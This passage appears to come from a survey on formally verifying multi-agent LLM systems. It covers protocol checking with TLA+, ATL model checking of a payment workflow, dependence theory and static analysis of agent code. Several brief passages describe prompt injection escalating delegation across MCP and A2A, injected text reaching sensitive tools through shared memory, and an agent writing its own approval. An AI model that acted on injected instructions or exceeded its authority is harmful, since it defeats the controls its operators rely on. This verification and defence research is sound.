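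Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the designer. All 48 protocols eventually passed the check, 30 (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 14 of the 16 easy ones. Checking each final protocol took less than a minute. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, often because an agent stopped too early or committed to waiting for one message when a different one was coming.

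All nine lock-only tasks passed on the first attempt, including a version of the dining philosophers with seven agents. Claude had the philosophers pick up their forks in a fixed order, a well-known solution. *DPBench* and TraceFix used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a model can probably recall a good protocol more easily than several agents can improvise one while acting at the same time.

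### What happened when agents ran the protocols

Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out the 48 tasks in simulation. They compared four ways of running them, with two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. With the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, the results were:

| How the agents ran | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
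|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the checked protocol; software rejects undeclared channels, labels and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| The same prompts, without those rejections | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room, without locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the two set-ups with enforcement and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues describe the smaller drop as an advantage of runtimes that use the verified protocol. But the prompt-only agents also received prompts from that protocol, so the difference between them and the monitored agents reflects enforcement more than verification.

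A separate comparison of checked and unchecked protocols on 15 tasks isolates the effect of verification. Checking cut deadlock and livelock by more than half and raised the average share of objectives met from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without injected faults.

In one software development task, TLC found that a developer agent and a testing agent could each hold a lock that the other needed. Runs with this protocol still met every objective when no faults were injected. With two faults injected per run, they met 70.8% of objectives on average, while runs with the repaired protocol met 100%. None of the nine runs with the unrepaired protocol ended in deadlock, so testers who counted only deadlocks would have missed the problem.

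Steps taken out of order caused the remaining deadlocks. For example, the repaired Payer might ignore its prompt and again wait for an approval before answering the balance query. Every message it sends would be on a declared channel, so the software would have nothing to reject, and the deadlock would return. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's current position in its program and rejecting steps that are out of order, but they had not yet built this.

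The bounds on the search are another weakness. By default, TLC allowed at most three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven for five tasks with many channels. Four passed again, while the fifth ran out of time at every limit, including three. When earlier checks ran out of time, the repairs sometimes simplified the protocol's branches and retries. TLC's result is valid for the simplified protocol, which may no longer do everything the task required. In the 15-task experiment, the tasks with such repairs showed mixed results.

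More enforcement isn't always better. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met all objectives in only 44.7% of runs, because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. ZipperGen could have a similar drawback because ordinary code controls the order of steps. A language model inside an *act* step cannot change that order, so the designer has to anticipate failures and write branches for them. This seems a good tradeoff for payments, since a stalled payment is usually less harmful than an improvised one, but a research task might need more freedom.

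### Requirements for a host agent

Both approaches concentrate on deadlock, but a system also needs requirements about delegation, failure and recovery. Allegrini and colleagues wrote thirty requirements covering these, sixteen for the host agent and fourteen for the lifecycle of each subtask.

The host agent model is a tuple with eight parts: the available agents, all external services (including those agents), the possible tasks, a registry of what each service can do, a core that interprets the user's request, an orchestrator that manages the subtasks, a communication layer, and the set of system states. A language model arranges the subtasks in a dependency graph. The lifecycle model is a transition system whose transitions depend on events such as a timeout.

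Four of the requirements, in simplified notation, are:

- AG(invoked(i) → completed(p)) for every subtask p on which i depends. The host agent starts a subtask only after its prerequisites are complete.
- AG(invoked(e) → validated(e)). The host agent uses a service e only after that service has passed validation.
- AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled)). Every subtask eventually ends.
- AG(response → every subtask was invoked). The user gets a response only after the host agent has started all the subtasks.

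If a host agent managed the payment, the rule about prerequisites would stop it from starting the Payer before the Checker had finished. But the rule would not stop a payment after a refusal, because the Checker completes its subtask even when it refuses an invoice. The rule about validation assumes that a correct validation module exists, although building one may be the hardest part. Subtasks are guaranteed to end only if the system limits retries.

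Some of the requirements also conflict. Suppose the Checker's subtask ends in *error*, a state it can never leave. The host agent then can't start the Payer's subtask, which depends on the Checker's. It also can't respond to the user, because it must start every subtask first. But under another of the thirty requirements, every request must eventually receive a response. The host agent could avoid this conflict only by switching to a plan without the Payer's subtask.

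A model checker would probably have found this conflict, but Allegrini and colleagues do not report running one. In their case study, they argue from the design that meeting the requirements would contain certain attacks. They did not check any deployed system, and they leave automatically extracting models from code for future work.

Other researchers have checked real agent software with TLA+, but for security faults. *AgentRFC* (2026) defines eleven principles for protocols such as MCP and A2A, and turns counterexamples from the model into 42 tests of official software libraries and servers. The tests confirmed violations in the actual software. The most important finding was that, when a bridge connects the two protocols, malicious instructions that enter through MCP can cause an agent to delegate more through A2A than it was originally authorised to. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent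 Protocol Composition* (2026) studied five protocols and likewise found that many failures appeared only in the implementations or when protocols were combined, so checking each protocol by itself would miss them.

### Whether the answers are right

Neither ZipperGen nor TraceFix checks the agents' judgement. The protocol can also be a poor choice. In a sample workflow on ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* page, an Editor reviews a draft tweet. If the Editor rejects it, the Writer revises it and sends it to the user without a second review. The workflow is free of deadlocks, but a company that wanted an editor to approve every tweet would need a different one.

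Bollig and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether protocols with valid coordination also give correct results. ZipperGen can have a language model write a protocol during a run, and it rejects any protocol with errors in syntax, types or data flow. The researchers asked several models to split an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. If the calculation involved division by zero, the whole result was supposed to be 0. ZipperGen accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's protocols at the first attempt and ran them to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the division to 0 and returned −10.

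## What can a group of agents bring about, and how does a computer check it?

A search for deadlocks treats all agents' choices alike, but a company worried about fraud also needs to know what particular agents can cause or prevent. For example, it may need to know whether the Analyst and the Payer together could get money out of the bank without the Checker, or whether the Checker alone could stop every payment. LTL cannot express these questions, because an LTL formula must hold on every trace, no matter which agent made which choice.

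*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic for what a coalition, any group of agents considered as acting together, can achieve. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), ATL and its extensions remain the main specification languages for tools that verify multi-agent systems.

### From transition systems to games

ATL formulas describe a concurrent game structure, which is a transition system that also records who chooses what. It has six parts:

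- k: the number of agents.
- Q: a finite set of states.
- Π: a set of basic facts.
- π: a labelling that gives the facts π(q) that hold in each state q.
- d: the number of moves dₐ(q) that agent a has in state q, always at least one.
- δ: a function that gives the next state δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) when agent 1 makes move j₁, agent 2 makes move j₂, and so on.

All agents move at the same time, and their combined moves determine exactly one next state. The payment model needs few changes. Every agent must have a move in every state, so each agent can always wait. Apart from waiting, only the Analyst can act in Idle and Returned, only the Checker in Submitted, and only the Payer in Approved. Nobody can change anything in Paid or Refused.

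A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next move for every possible history of states. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p

means that the agents in coalition A have strategies which ensure that p eventually holds, whatever the other agents do. Designers can also combine ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with G, U and X (next). If A contains every agent, the formula means only that they could reach p by working together. If A is empty, it means that p is inevitable.

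Accountants use the term "separation of duties" for the rule that nobody who requests or makes a payment may also authorise it. For the payment example, the rule becomes

¬⟨⟨Analyst, Payer⟩⟩F paid

The Analyst and the Payer have no joint strategy that guarantees a payment.

### Running the algorithm by hand

The algorithm for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p works backwards from the goal. It uses an operation called Pre. For a coalition A and a set of states ρ, Pre(A, ρ) contains every state in which the members of A have moves that take the system into ρ at the next step, whichever moves the others make. The algorithm computes

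ρ₀ = the states where p holds

ρᵢ₊₁ = ρᵢ ∪ Pre(A, ρᵢ)

and stops when a step adds nothing. The formula is true in exactly the states of the final set.

For the Analyst and the Payer, ρ₀ contains only Paid. The first step adds Approved, because the Payer can pay. Only Submitted leads to Approved, and the Checker can refuse there, so the second step adds nothing. The initial state, Idle, is not in the final set, so separation of duties holds. The table shows this run and four others.

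| Coalition | Start | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds | Step 3 adds | Can it force a payment from Idle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, Payer | Paid | Approved | nothing | – | no |
| Analyst, Checker | Paid | nothing | – | – | no |
| Checker, Payer | Paid | Approved | Submitted | nothing | no |
| All three | Paid | Approved | Submitted | Idle, Returned | yes |
| Analyst, Payer, with automatic approval of small invoices | Paid | Approved | Idle | nothing | yes |

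In the last row, the company automatically approves new invoices below 500 euros. This adds an arrow from Idle to Approved, which the Analyst controls. The LTL formula for "no payment before approval" still holds, because every payment still passes through Approved. But the Analyst and the Payer can now move money by themselves, and with enough small invoices they could move a lot of it.

The requirement "the Analyst and the Payer can't pay without approval" might mean either formula. Researchers have started to use language models to translate such requirements into formulas, as in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026). A translator that chose the LTL formula here would miss the problem.

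For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p, the algorithm starts with all states where p holds and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition cannot force the next state to be in the set. The Checker can keep the payment model out of Paid forever by refusing every invoice, so ⟨⟨Checker⟩⟩G ¬paid is true in Idle. In games where agents take turns, like this one, the remaining agents can prevent an outcome whenever a coalition cannot force it.

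This is not always true when agents choose simultaneously. Suppose the Analyst forges one of two invoices and the Checker has time to open only one. The Analyst can't guarantee that the forgery gets through, and the Checker can't guarantee catching it. A Checker that opens one at random catches the forgery half the time, whichever invoice the Analyst forges, but ATL can't express this because it has no probabilities.

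### Why the cost rises

Alur and colleagues proved that model checking ATL takes time O(m·ℓ), where m is the number of transitions in the game and ℓ is the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be large because it includes every combination of the agents' moves. If ten agents each have four moves in a state, that state alone has 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million.

The number of states grows in the same way. One payment has six states, but ten separate payments in progress at once have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Engineers call this the state-space explosion. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the complete game, but that size is typically exponential in the size of the description a designer writes.

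More expressive formulas take longer to check. In the extended logic ATL*, any LTL formula can follow ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. A designer could ask, for example, whether the Checker can ensure that, if invoices keep arriving for ever, answers also keep coming for ever. Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For formulas of bounded length, the time is still polynomial in the size of the game.

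*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends these formulas with limits on long-run averages, such as the average cost of handling an invoice. A coalition must have one strategy that meets both the temporal goal and the limit, so checking the two separately is not enough. With a single average per coalition, checking has the same worst-case complexity as for ATL*.

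### When agents cannot see everything

So far, every agent could see the complete state, but a real Checker can't tell a good forgery from a genuine invoice. Let *correct* hold once the Checker has approved a genuine invoice or refused a forged one. With full information, ⟨⟨Checker⟩⟩F correct is true in Submitted, because the Checker can use the strategy of approving genuine invoices and refusing forged ones. It can't follow this strategy if both kinds look the same to it. The model checker should therefore consider only uniform strategies, in which an agent makes the same move whenever it has the same information.

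With this restriction, no algorithm can decide every ATL question for agents that remember everything they have observed. Alur and colleagues stated this result in 2002, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

Dima and Ţiplea turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 together can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. The third agent's choices determine which part of the machine's tape a run of the game represents. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the run for one cell of the tape from the run for the separator beside it, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that separator's run from the run for the next cell. Each agent must act the same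 way in runs it cannot distinguish, so the agents' actions for one cell constrain their actions for the next. The two agents can avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's computation. An algorithm that could always determine whether they have such strategies would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The undecidability proof needs at least two cooperating agents with different partial views and unlimited memory. For a single agent with partial information, Alur and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable in exponential time, at least in games where agents take turns. If agents act only on what they currently observe, they have finitely many strategies, and a program can try them all. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable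 for certain classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Every real agent has finite memory, but a language model can hold so many different texts in its context that this limit offers little practical help.

Checking separation of duties avoids much of this difficulty. Assuming full information gives the Analyst and the Payer more strategies than they really have, so if they cannot force a payment under that assumption, they cannot force one with less information. The faster, full-information algorithm is therefore safe for proving that suspects *lack* an ability, but it can overstate the abilities of agents the company relies on.

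### What the tools handle

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a model checker that combines ATL with a logic of knowledge. Its formulas can include Kᵢφ, "agent i knows φ". Like Wooldridge's experimental language, it defines knowledge through local states. A designer could require that whenever the Payer pays, it knows that the Checker has approved. MCMAS has an option for uniform strategies, and it avoids the undecidable case because agents act only on their current local state. If a coalition can reach its goal, the tool can often return the strategy.

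MCMAS represents whole sets of states as decision diagrams, so it need not list every state. How well this works depends on the problem. In one logic puzzle, children work out from each other's answers whether they have mud on their foreheads. MCMAS handled 120 children in about 13 minutes. In another, prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch must work out when all of them have visited a room. The check took less than half a second for five prisoners but at least 100 minutes for 25. Lomuscio and colleagues also report a case closer to the payment example. A client orders software and hardware from several companies under a contract with penalties, and the model has about a million reachable states. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool for the full logic ATL*.

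PRISM-games adds probabilities. In its concurrent stochastic games, the agents' combined moves determine a probability for each possible next state, and agents may choose their moves at random. The tool could therefore calculate the Checker's one-in-two chance of catching the forged invoice. It can also look for equilibria between agents with different goals. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) notes that PRISM-games constructs the whole game, so it too is limited by the state-space explosion.

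Designers rarely know the probabilities exactly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games so that a designer can give an interval for each probability. The tool then treats nature as an adversary that picks the worst values within the intervals. With 16 GB of memory and a two-hour limit, it solved games between two sides with opposite goals that had over 2 million states and 10 million transitions. The intervals at most doubled the time. When the two sides had different but not opposite goals, the largest games solved had about 0.4 million states, and the intervals could add much more time. One robot game with 20,450 states took 9 seconds without intervals and 48 minutes with them.

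Even small intervals around a model's probabilities can change the answer. In one benchmark, a radio user tries to get messages past a jammer in at least half of the time slots. The user can guarantee a 0.84 probability of success when the model's probabilities are exact, but only 0.80 when each can be off by 0.01.

Some models also describe what agents believe about one another. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) give a logic for statements such as "agent A will eventually trust agent B, with probability at least p, to complete a task". Trust in their logic depends on the whole history of events. Model checking is again undecidable in general, but they identify restricted versions that are decidable.

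All these results are for a fixed number of agents, but a marketplace may have ten suppliers today and a thousand next year. Parameterised verification aims to prove a requirement for every number of agents built from the same template. One common method is to find a cutoff, which is a system size with the property that if the requirement holds for systems up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. A cutoff can't be found for every system, so researchers look for classes of systems that have one. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions of MCMAS for an unbounded number of agents and for open systems, which agents may join and leave.

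If an agent contains a small neural network, a verifier can examine the network itself. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any given combination of units with positive inputs, the network computes a linear function, which is easy to check. There are many possible combinations, so verifiers try to rule out many at once. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex method to check aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools handle much larger networks, and researchers have also checked systems of several neural agents over a limited number of steps.

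Language models are much larger still, and the requirements they must meet are harder to state. Engineers can use ranges of distance, angle and speed to describe when two aircraft are approaching each other dangerously, but nobody can describe all forged invoices this way.

### Putting a language model into the game

Researchers have done little to connect this kind of model checking with language-model agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports no known earlier work that uses it to check whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its system instead checks individual messages during the run, because this is fast enough for live deployment.

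To include a language model in a game, a designer must decide what to assume about its choices. The payment model has no assumptions about them. This is sound for safety properties, as long as the game includes every move the agent can really make, such as using server access to write an approval itself.

For other requirements, assuming unrestricted choice is often too pessimistic. A Checker that may do anything may return the same invoice forever or approve every forgery, so the model checker will report that invoices may go unanswered and that the company may pay forged ones, even if the real Checker is quite reliable.

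Coalition formulas can instead be too optimistic. Agents inside ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ play as well as possible, which is a cautious assumption about suspected fraudsters but a generous one about a Checker. Separation of duties holds in the payment model because the Checker *could* refuse every invoice. It would hold even if the Checker's language model approved every invoice in practice, or if the company treated two days of silence as approval, since the Checker could still refuse in time.

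One remedy is to specify what the Checker does. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) defines a variant of ATL in which a coalition follows prescribed rules rather than the best available strategy. In its example, two trains approach a narrow tunnel from opposite ends, and the rules give priority to the more urgent one. The trains can ensure that both pass safely if both follow the rules, but not if only one does. A rule for the Checker might be to refuse every invoice whose amount differs from the order. Ordinary code could enforce this rule, and a proof could then rely on it. Detecting forgeries that match an order would still depend on the language model.

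The designer can estimate a probability for that judgement. Suppose the Checker approved 3 of 1,000 forged invoices in tests, or 0.3%. If the Analyst submits 100 forgeries and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%. But the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, so that chance could be anywhere from 6% to 58%. The method of He and Parker would use the worst value in the interval. It also requires every possible outcome to have a probability above zero, so the designer must decide which outcomes are possible, including whether to count kinds of error that the Checker never made in testing.

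A confidence interval accounts for chance in the test sample, but not for later changes in the error rate. The rate may change when the provider updates the language model, and the designer then needs new tests and a new proof. It may also rise because the Analyst learns which forgeries the Checker tends to miss. The designer can include this in the game by giving the Analyst a separate move for each known kind of forgery, each with its own interval. The model checker then analyzes the game as if the Analyst will choose whichever kind works best.

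## How can one agent's dependence on another be written as mathematics?

In the payment game, the Analyst and the Payer can't force a payment without the Checker. From this result alone, the company can't work out what the Analyst needs from the Checker, whether the Analyst has anything to offer in return, or which other agents would behave differently if the Checker got a new language model. These are questions about dependence. One agent depends on another when the other's actions affect whether it reaches its goal, what it decides or whether its work is correct, and each of these three kinds of dependence has its own mathematics.

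### Dependence for goals

Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, took a first step towards a computational theory of dependence. In their definition, x depends on y for an act if the act is useful for reaching a state that x wants, x is unable to bring that state about, and y is able to. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, added plans, so that software could work out who depends on whom. In simplified notation:

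depends(i, j, g, p, a) = wants(i, g) ∧ achieves(p, g) ∧ uses(p, a) ∧ ¬can(i, a) ∧ can(j, a)

Agent i depends on agent j for action a if i has goal g, plan p achieves g, p uses a, and j can perform a but i can't. Suppose the Analyst's goal is to get invoice 17 paid, and its plan is *submit, approve, pay*. It can only submit, so it depends on the Checker for *approve* and on the Payer for *pay*.

An agent can also depend on another for a resource. Sichman and Demazeau treat resources separately because lending something is usually less work than doing something. A person with a dictionary can translate a word for a colleague, or lend the dictionary and carry on working. The Payer could make the transfer or lend the Analyst its bank credentials. Lending them would save the Payer some work, but it would also end the Analyst's dependence on the Payer, and the company may have wanted that dependence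 as a safeguard.

A dependence network collects all these relations. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, distinguishes three patterns between two agents.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | One agent depends on the other, which doesn't depend on it | A supplier's Analyst needs the Checker's approval, and the Checker needs nothing from the Analyst |
| Mutual | Each depends on the other for the same goal | An Analyst and a Payer in one company both want the rent paid; one prepares the payment and the other makes it |
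| Reciprocal | Each depends on the other for a different goal | The Analyst wants invoice 17 paid, and the Checker wants a delivery record that only the Analyst has |

Mutual dependence leads to cooperation, and reciprocal dependence leads to exchange. Sichman advises agents to prefer partners who share their goal, because in an exchange one side may get what it wanted and give nothing back.

In Sichman's example of a research laboratory, a telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and a signal processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. The network shows that they can help each other. Both also have to review a paper on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can analyse it, so the network shows before anyone starts work that this goal cannot be achieved.

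Dependence exists whether or not the agents know about it, but they can bargain only over the dependences they know about. In Sichman's system, each new agent announces its goals, actions, resources and plans, and the system assumes these announcements are sincere. An Agent Card in the A2A protocol lists an agent's skills but not its goals, so other agents could use these cards to find agents they depend on, but not agents that depend on them.

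### What alternative partners change

Under this definition, an agent can depend on another that isn't indispensable. To test whether an agent is indispensable, one can remove it from the network and look for a plan in which each action can be performed by at least one remaining agent. If the company adds a second Checker with the same powers, the formula still makes the Analyst dependent on each Checker, but neither is indispensable. This assumes that the two Checkers don't fail together, for example during an outage of a language model that both use.

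Alternative plans have a similar effect. The supplier might be able to sell the unpaid invoice to a finance company at a discount and get most of its money without the Checker. Huang and colleagues distinguish strong dependence, where one agent needs another, from weak dependence, where it is only better off relying on the other. If the supplier can sell the invoice, it depends on the Checker only weakly and is in a better position to complain about slow decisions.

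More coalitions are also possible when several agents can do the same task. Two Checkers and three Payers, for example, could handle the Analyst's invoice in six combinations. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) translates dependence relations into logical rules and uses existing algorithms to compute every coalition that could achieve the agents' goals. The method can also attach a degree of certainty to each relation and compare coalitions by how certain they are to succeed.

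These networks show that an agent can approve invoices, but not whether it will, or whether it will approve only genuine ones. The formula also leaves out agents that can only obstruct. A fraud monitor that can freeze the account performs no action in the Analyst's plan, so the network shows no dependence on it. Sichman and Demazeau's informal definition includes agents that can prevent another from reaching its goal, but their formula covers only help. The coalition formulas of ATL would show the monitor's power if the game included its moves.

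### Dependence in games

A dependence network shows that two agents could help each other, but not whether the help is worth its cost. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, define dependence through the players' preferences. Let σ be a profile, which is a choice of one strategy for each player. Player i depends on player j in σ if j's strategy is the best one for i, given what everyone else does:

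for every alternative strategy σ′ⱼ of player j, i likes the outcome of σ at least as much as the outcome of (σ′ⱼ, σ₋ⱼ)

Here σ₋ⱼ stands for the strategies of all players except j. In an ordinary best response, a player's strategy is best for that player. Grossi and Turrini allow it to be best for another player, in which case the first player does the other a favour.

For example, suppose the supplier's Analyst can send full or minimal paperwork, and the customer's Checker can decide quickly or slowly. Each side starts with a payoff of 1. Full paperwork costs the supplier 1 and saves the customer 2. A quick decision costs the customer 1 and is worth 2 to the supplier. The payoffs, with the supplier's first, are:

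| | Checker decides quickly | Checker decides slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst sends full paperwork** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Analyst sends minimal paperwork** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by withholding its favour, whatever the other does, but both do better if both grant their favours (2, 2) than if both withhold them (1, 1).

Consider full paperwork and a quick decision. If only the Checker changed its move, the supplier's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so the Analyst depends on the Checker. If only the Analyst changed its move, the customer's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so the Checker depends on the Analyst. Neither depends on itself, because each could raise its own payoff to 3 by withholding its favour. The same calculation for all four outcomes gives:

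| Outcome | Payoffs | Analyst depends on | Checker depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, quick | 2, 2 | Checker | Analyst |
| Minimal, quick | 3, 0 | Checker and itself | nobody |
| Full, slow | 0, 3 | nobody | Analyst and itself |
| Minimal, slow | 1, 1 | itself | itself |

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player depends on itself. In this example, the only such outcome is minimal paperwork and a slow decision. With full paperwork and a quick decision, the Analyst and the Checker depend on each other, forming a cycle.

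Grossi and Turrini prove that such cycles correspond to possible agreements. They call an outcome reciprocal if the players can be divided into separate groups, each connected by a cycle, where a player that depends on itself counts as a group of one. An outcome is reciprocal exactly when the players could make it an equilibrium by exchanging control of their moves while keeping their own preferences.

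In the example, the supplier would choose the Checker's speed and the customer would choose the amount of paperwork. A quick decision gives the supplier 2 instead of 0 if the paperwork is full, and 3 instead of 1 if it is minimal, so the supplier always chooses "quick". By the same arithmetic, the customer always chooses "full", so they each get 2.

Grossi and Turrini illustrate the exchange with a puzzle about two horsemen. A passer-by offers a prize to the owner of the slower horse, so both riders hold back and the race never ends. Another passer-by advises them to swap horses, and now each rider has a reason to go fast.

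Companies are unlikely to swap control of their agents, but they could exchange conditional commitments. For example, the Checker could commit to deciding within two days if the Analyst sends full paperwork. Each side would then get 2 instead of 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such deals benefit both sides. If each favour took more from the giver than it gave the receiver, the outcome would still be reciprocal, but both sides would be worse off. The theorem also doesn't show that the two sides would keep to a deal. Once the paperwork has arrived, the Checker's side can still gain 1 by deciding slowly.

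In larger groups, some players may be able to make a deal without the others. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, describe three jurors who all want a defendant found guilty, although each would rather leave the guilty votes to the other two. If all three vote "innocent", each gets 1. If jurors 2 and 3 vote "guilty" and juror 1 votes "innocent", juror 1 gets 4 and the other two get 2 each. Jurors 2 and 3 depend on each other in this outcome, so they can gain from an agreement even if juror 1 takes advantage of it.

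Since the definition requires only that i likes the outcome "at least as much", it is satisfied even when j's move makes no difference to i. If the supplier didn't care how fast the Checker was, it would count as dependent on the Checker in every outcome. A designer should therefore also look at how much i would lose if j changed its move. The bigger practical problem is that someone has to write down the payoffs, and a supplier may not want to reveal its own.

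### Which decisions an agent can optimise alone

A designer who knows the payoffs may want to compute the best strategy for each agent. The best rule for one decision may depend on how another agent makes a different decision, so the designer has to know which decision to work out first. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) addresses this problem. An influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and arrows into a chance event or payoff show what affects it. In the multi-agent version, each decision and payoff belongs to a particular agent.

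Decision D strategically relies on decision D′ if:

there are two profiles σ and σ′ that differ only in the rule for D′, and some rule for D that is optimal under σ but not under σ′

(A further condition excludes rules that fail only in situations that had no chance of arising under σ.)

Suppose the Analyst decides whether to forge an invoice, and the Checker loses money if it approves a forgery. Genuine invoices always look genuine, and so do half of the forgeries. The Checker receives an invoice that looks genuine. If the Analyst forges 1% of its invoices, the chance that this one is forged is about 0.5%, and the Checker should probably approve it. If the Analyst forges half of them, the chance is one in three, and the Checker should probably refuse. The Checker's decision therefore depends on how often the Analyst forges. The Analyst's decision also depends on the Checker's, because forgery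 pays only if the Checker approves, so the designer must solve the two decisions together.

If the Checker could always recognise forgeries, its best rule would be to approve genuine invoices and refuse forged ones, no matter how often the Analyst forged one. The designer could then optimise the Checker's decision first and the Analyst's afterwards.

Software can test for strategic relevance using only the arrows. It adds an imaginary input to D′ that changes how the other agent decides, then checks whether the payoff of D's agent could still vary with that input when what D's agent observes and chooses is fixed. If not, D doesn't rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If so, D relies on D′ for at least some probabilities and payoffs, though perhaps not for the real ones.

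The test shows how a contract can change one agent's dependence on another. Suppose the Payer sees whether the Checker has approved an invoice, and the contract makes the Payer's operator liable only for unapproved payments. The Payer can then choose its best rule without knowing how the Checker decides. If the operator is also liable for paying forged invoices, seeing the approval is no longer enough, because its value as evidence depends on how careful the Checker is. The Payer's decision now relies on the Checker's decision and the Analyst's.

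Koller and Milch's algorithm solves decisions in an order that follows these relations, and treats each cycle as a smaller game. This can greatly reduce computation when few decisions rely on one another. The method assumes that agents remember what they have seen and done, but a language model that loses the start of a long conversation may not meet this assumption.

### Dependence for information

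An agent's work can also be wrong because another agent gave it bad information. Luo and colleagues represent such dependence with a graph that has an arrow from agent a to agent b if b takes input from a in any state of the runs under consideration. They call a group of agents an independent component if no arrow enters it from outside.

Suppose the Checker refuses every invoice whose amount differs from the order. If the Payer's bank interface requires the Checker's approval, the Checker can ensure by itself that no such invoice gets paid. But it is not an independent component, because it receives the invoice from the Analyst. The Analyst and the Checker together form an independent component, since they take no input from the Payer before the payment. Luo and colleagues say that a group has "full contribution" to a result if it is the smallest group that both ensures the result and takes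 no input from outside. A designer who wants to change the result needs to change only that group's behaviour.

Testing a group of n agents for full contribution takes time O(m²·n²·l·2ⁿ), where m is the number of states and l is the length of the formula. The factor 2ⁿ appears because the algorithm checks every subgroup. Luo and colleagues therefore use the graph to arrange agents in layers, which makes the search more efficient.

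The graph doesn't show when information arrives. If the Payer sends the Analyst a receipt after a payment and the designer adds an arrow for it, the arrows form a loop from Analyst to Checker to Payer and back to Analyst. Every agent then seems to depend on every other, although the receipt arrives too late to affect that payment.

### Extracting dependencies from code

Few developers draw such graphs for their systems. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds one from a program's source code without running it. The graph's nodes represent agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, such as a requirement for human approval. Its edges show which components belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow.

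Ordinary code analysis misses many of these connections. A developer might define the Checker with a list of tools and a "handoff" to the Payer. A general-purpose analyser treats these as ordinary values passed to a function, but the agent framework interprets them as permission to use the tools and transfer control. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

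If the Analyst writes to a shared memory that the Payer reads, AgentFlow records a path from the Analyst through the memory to the Payer. Instructions hidden in an invoice could reach the Payer along this path without passing through the Checker, even if the agents' messages follow the payment protocol exactly.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub to find places where text from a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. The median time per project was about 14 seconds. AgentFlow reported 4,357 separate findings in 238 projects, or 4.4% of the total. The sensitive tool could send data outside the system in 129 of these projects, access files in 74, query a database in 42, and execute commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one kind of risk.

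Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but AgentFlow had overestimated the tool's danger, for example because the tool could only read from a database. They also inspected 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow hadn't reported, and found nine risks it had missed. It had trouble with custom wrappers around commands and with tools that agents acquire while running.

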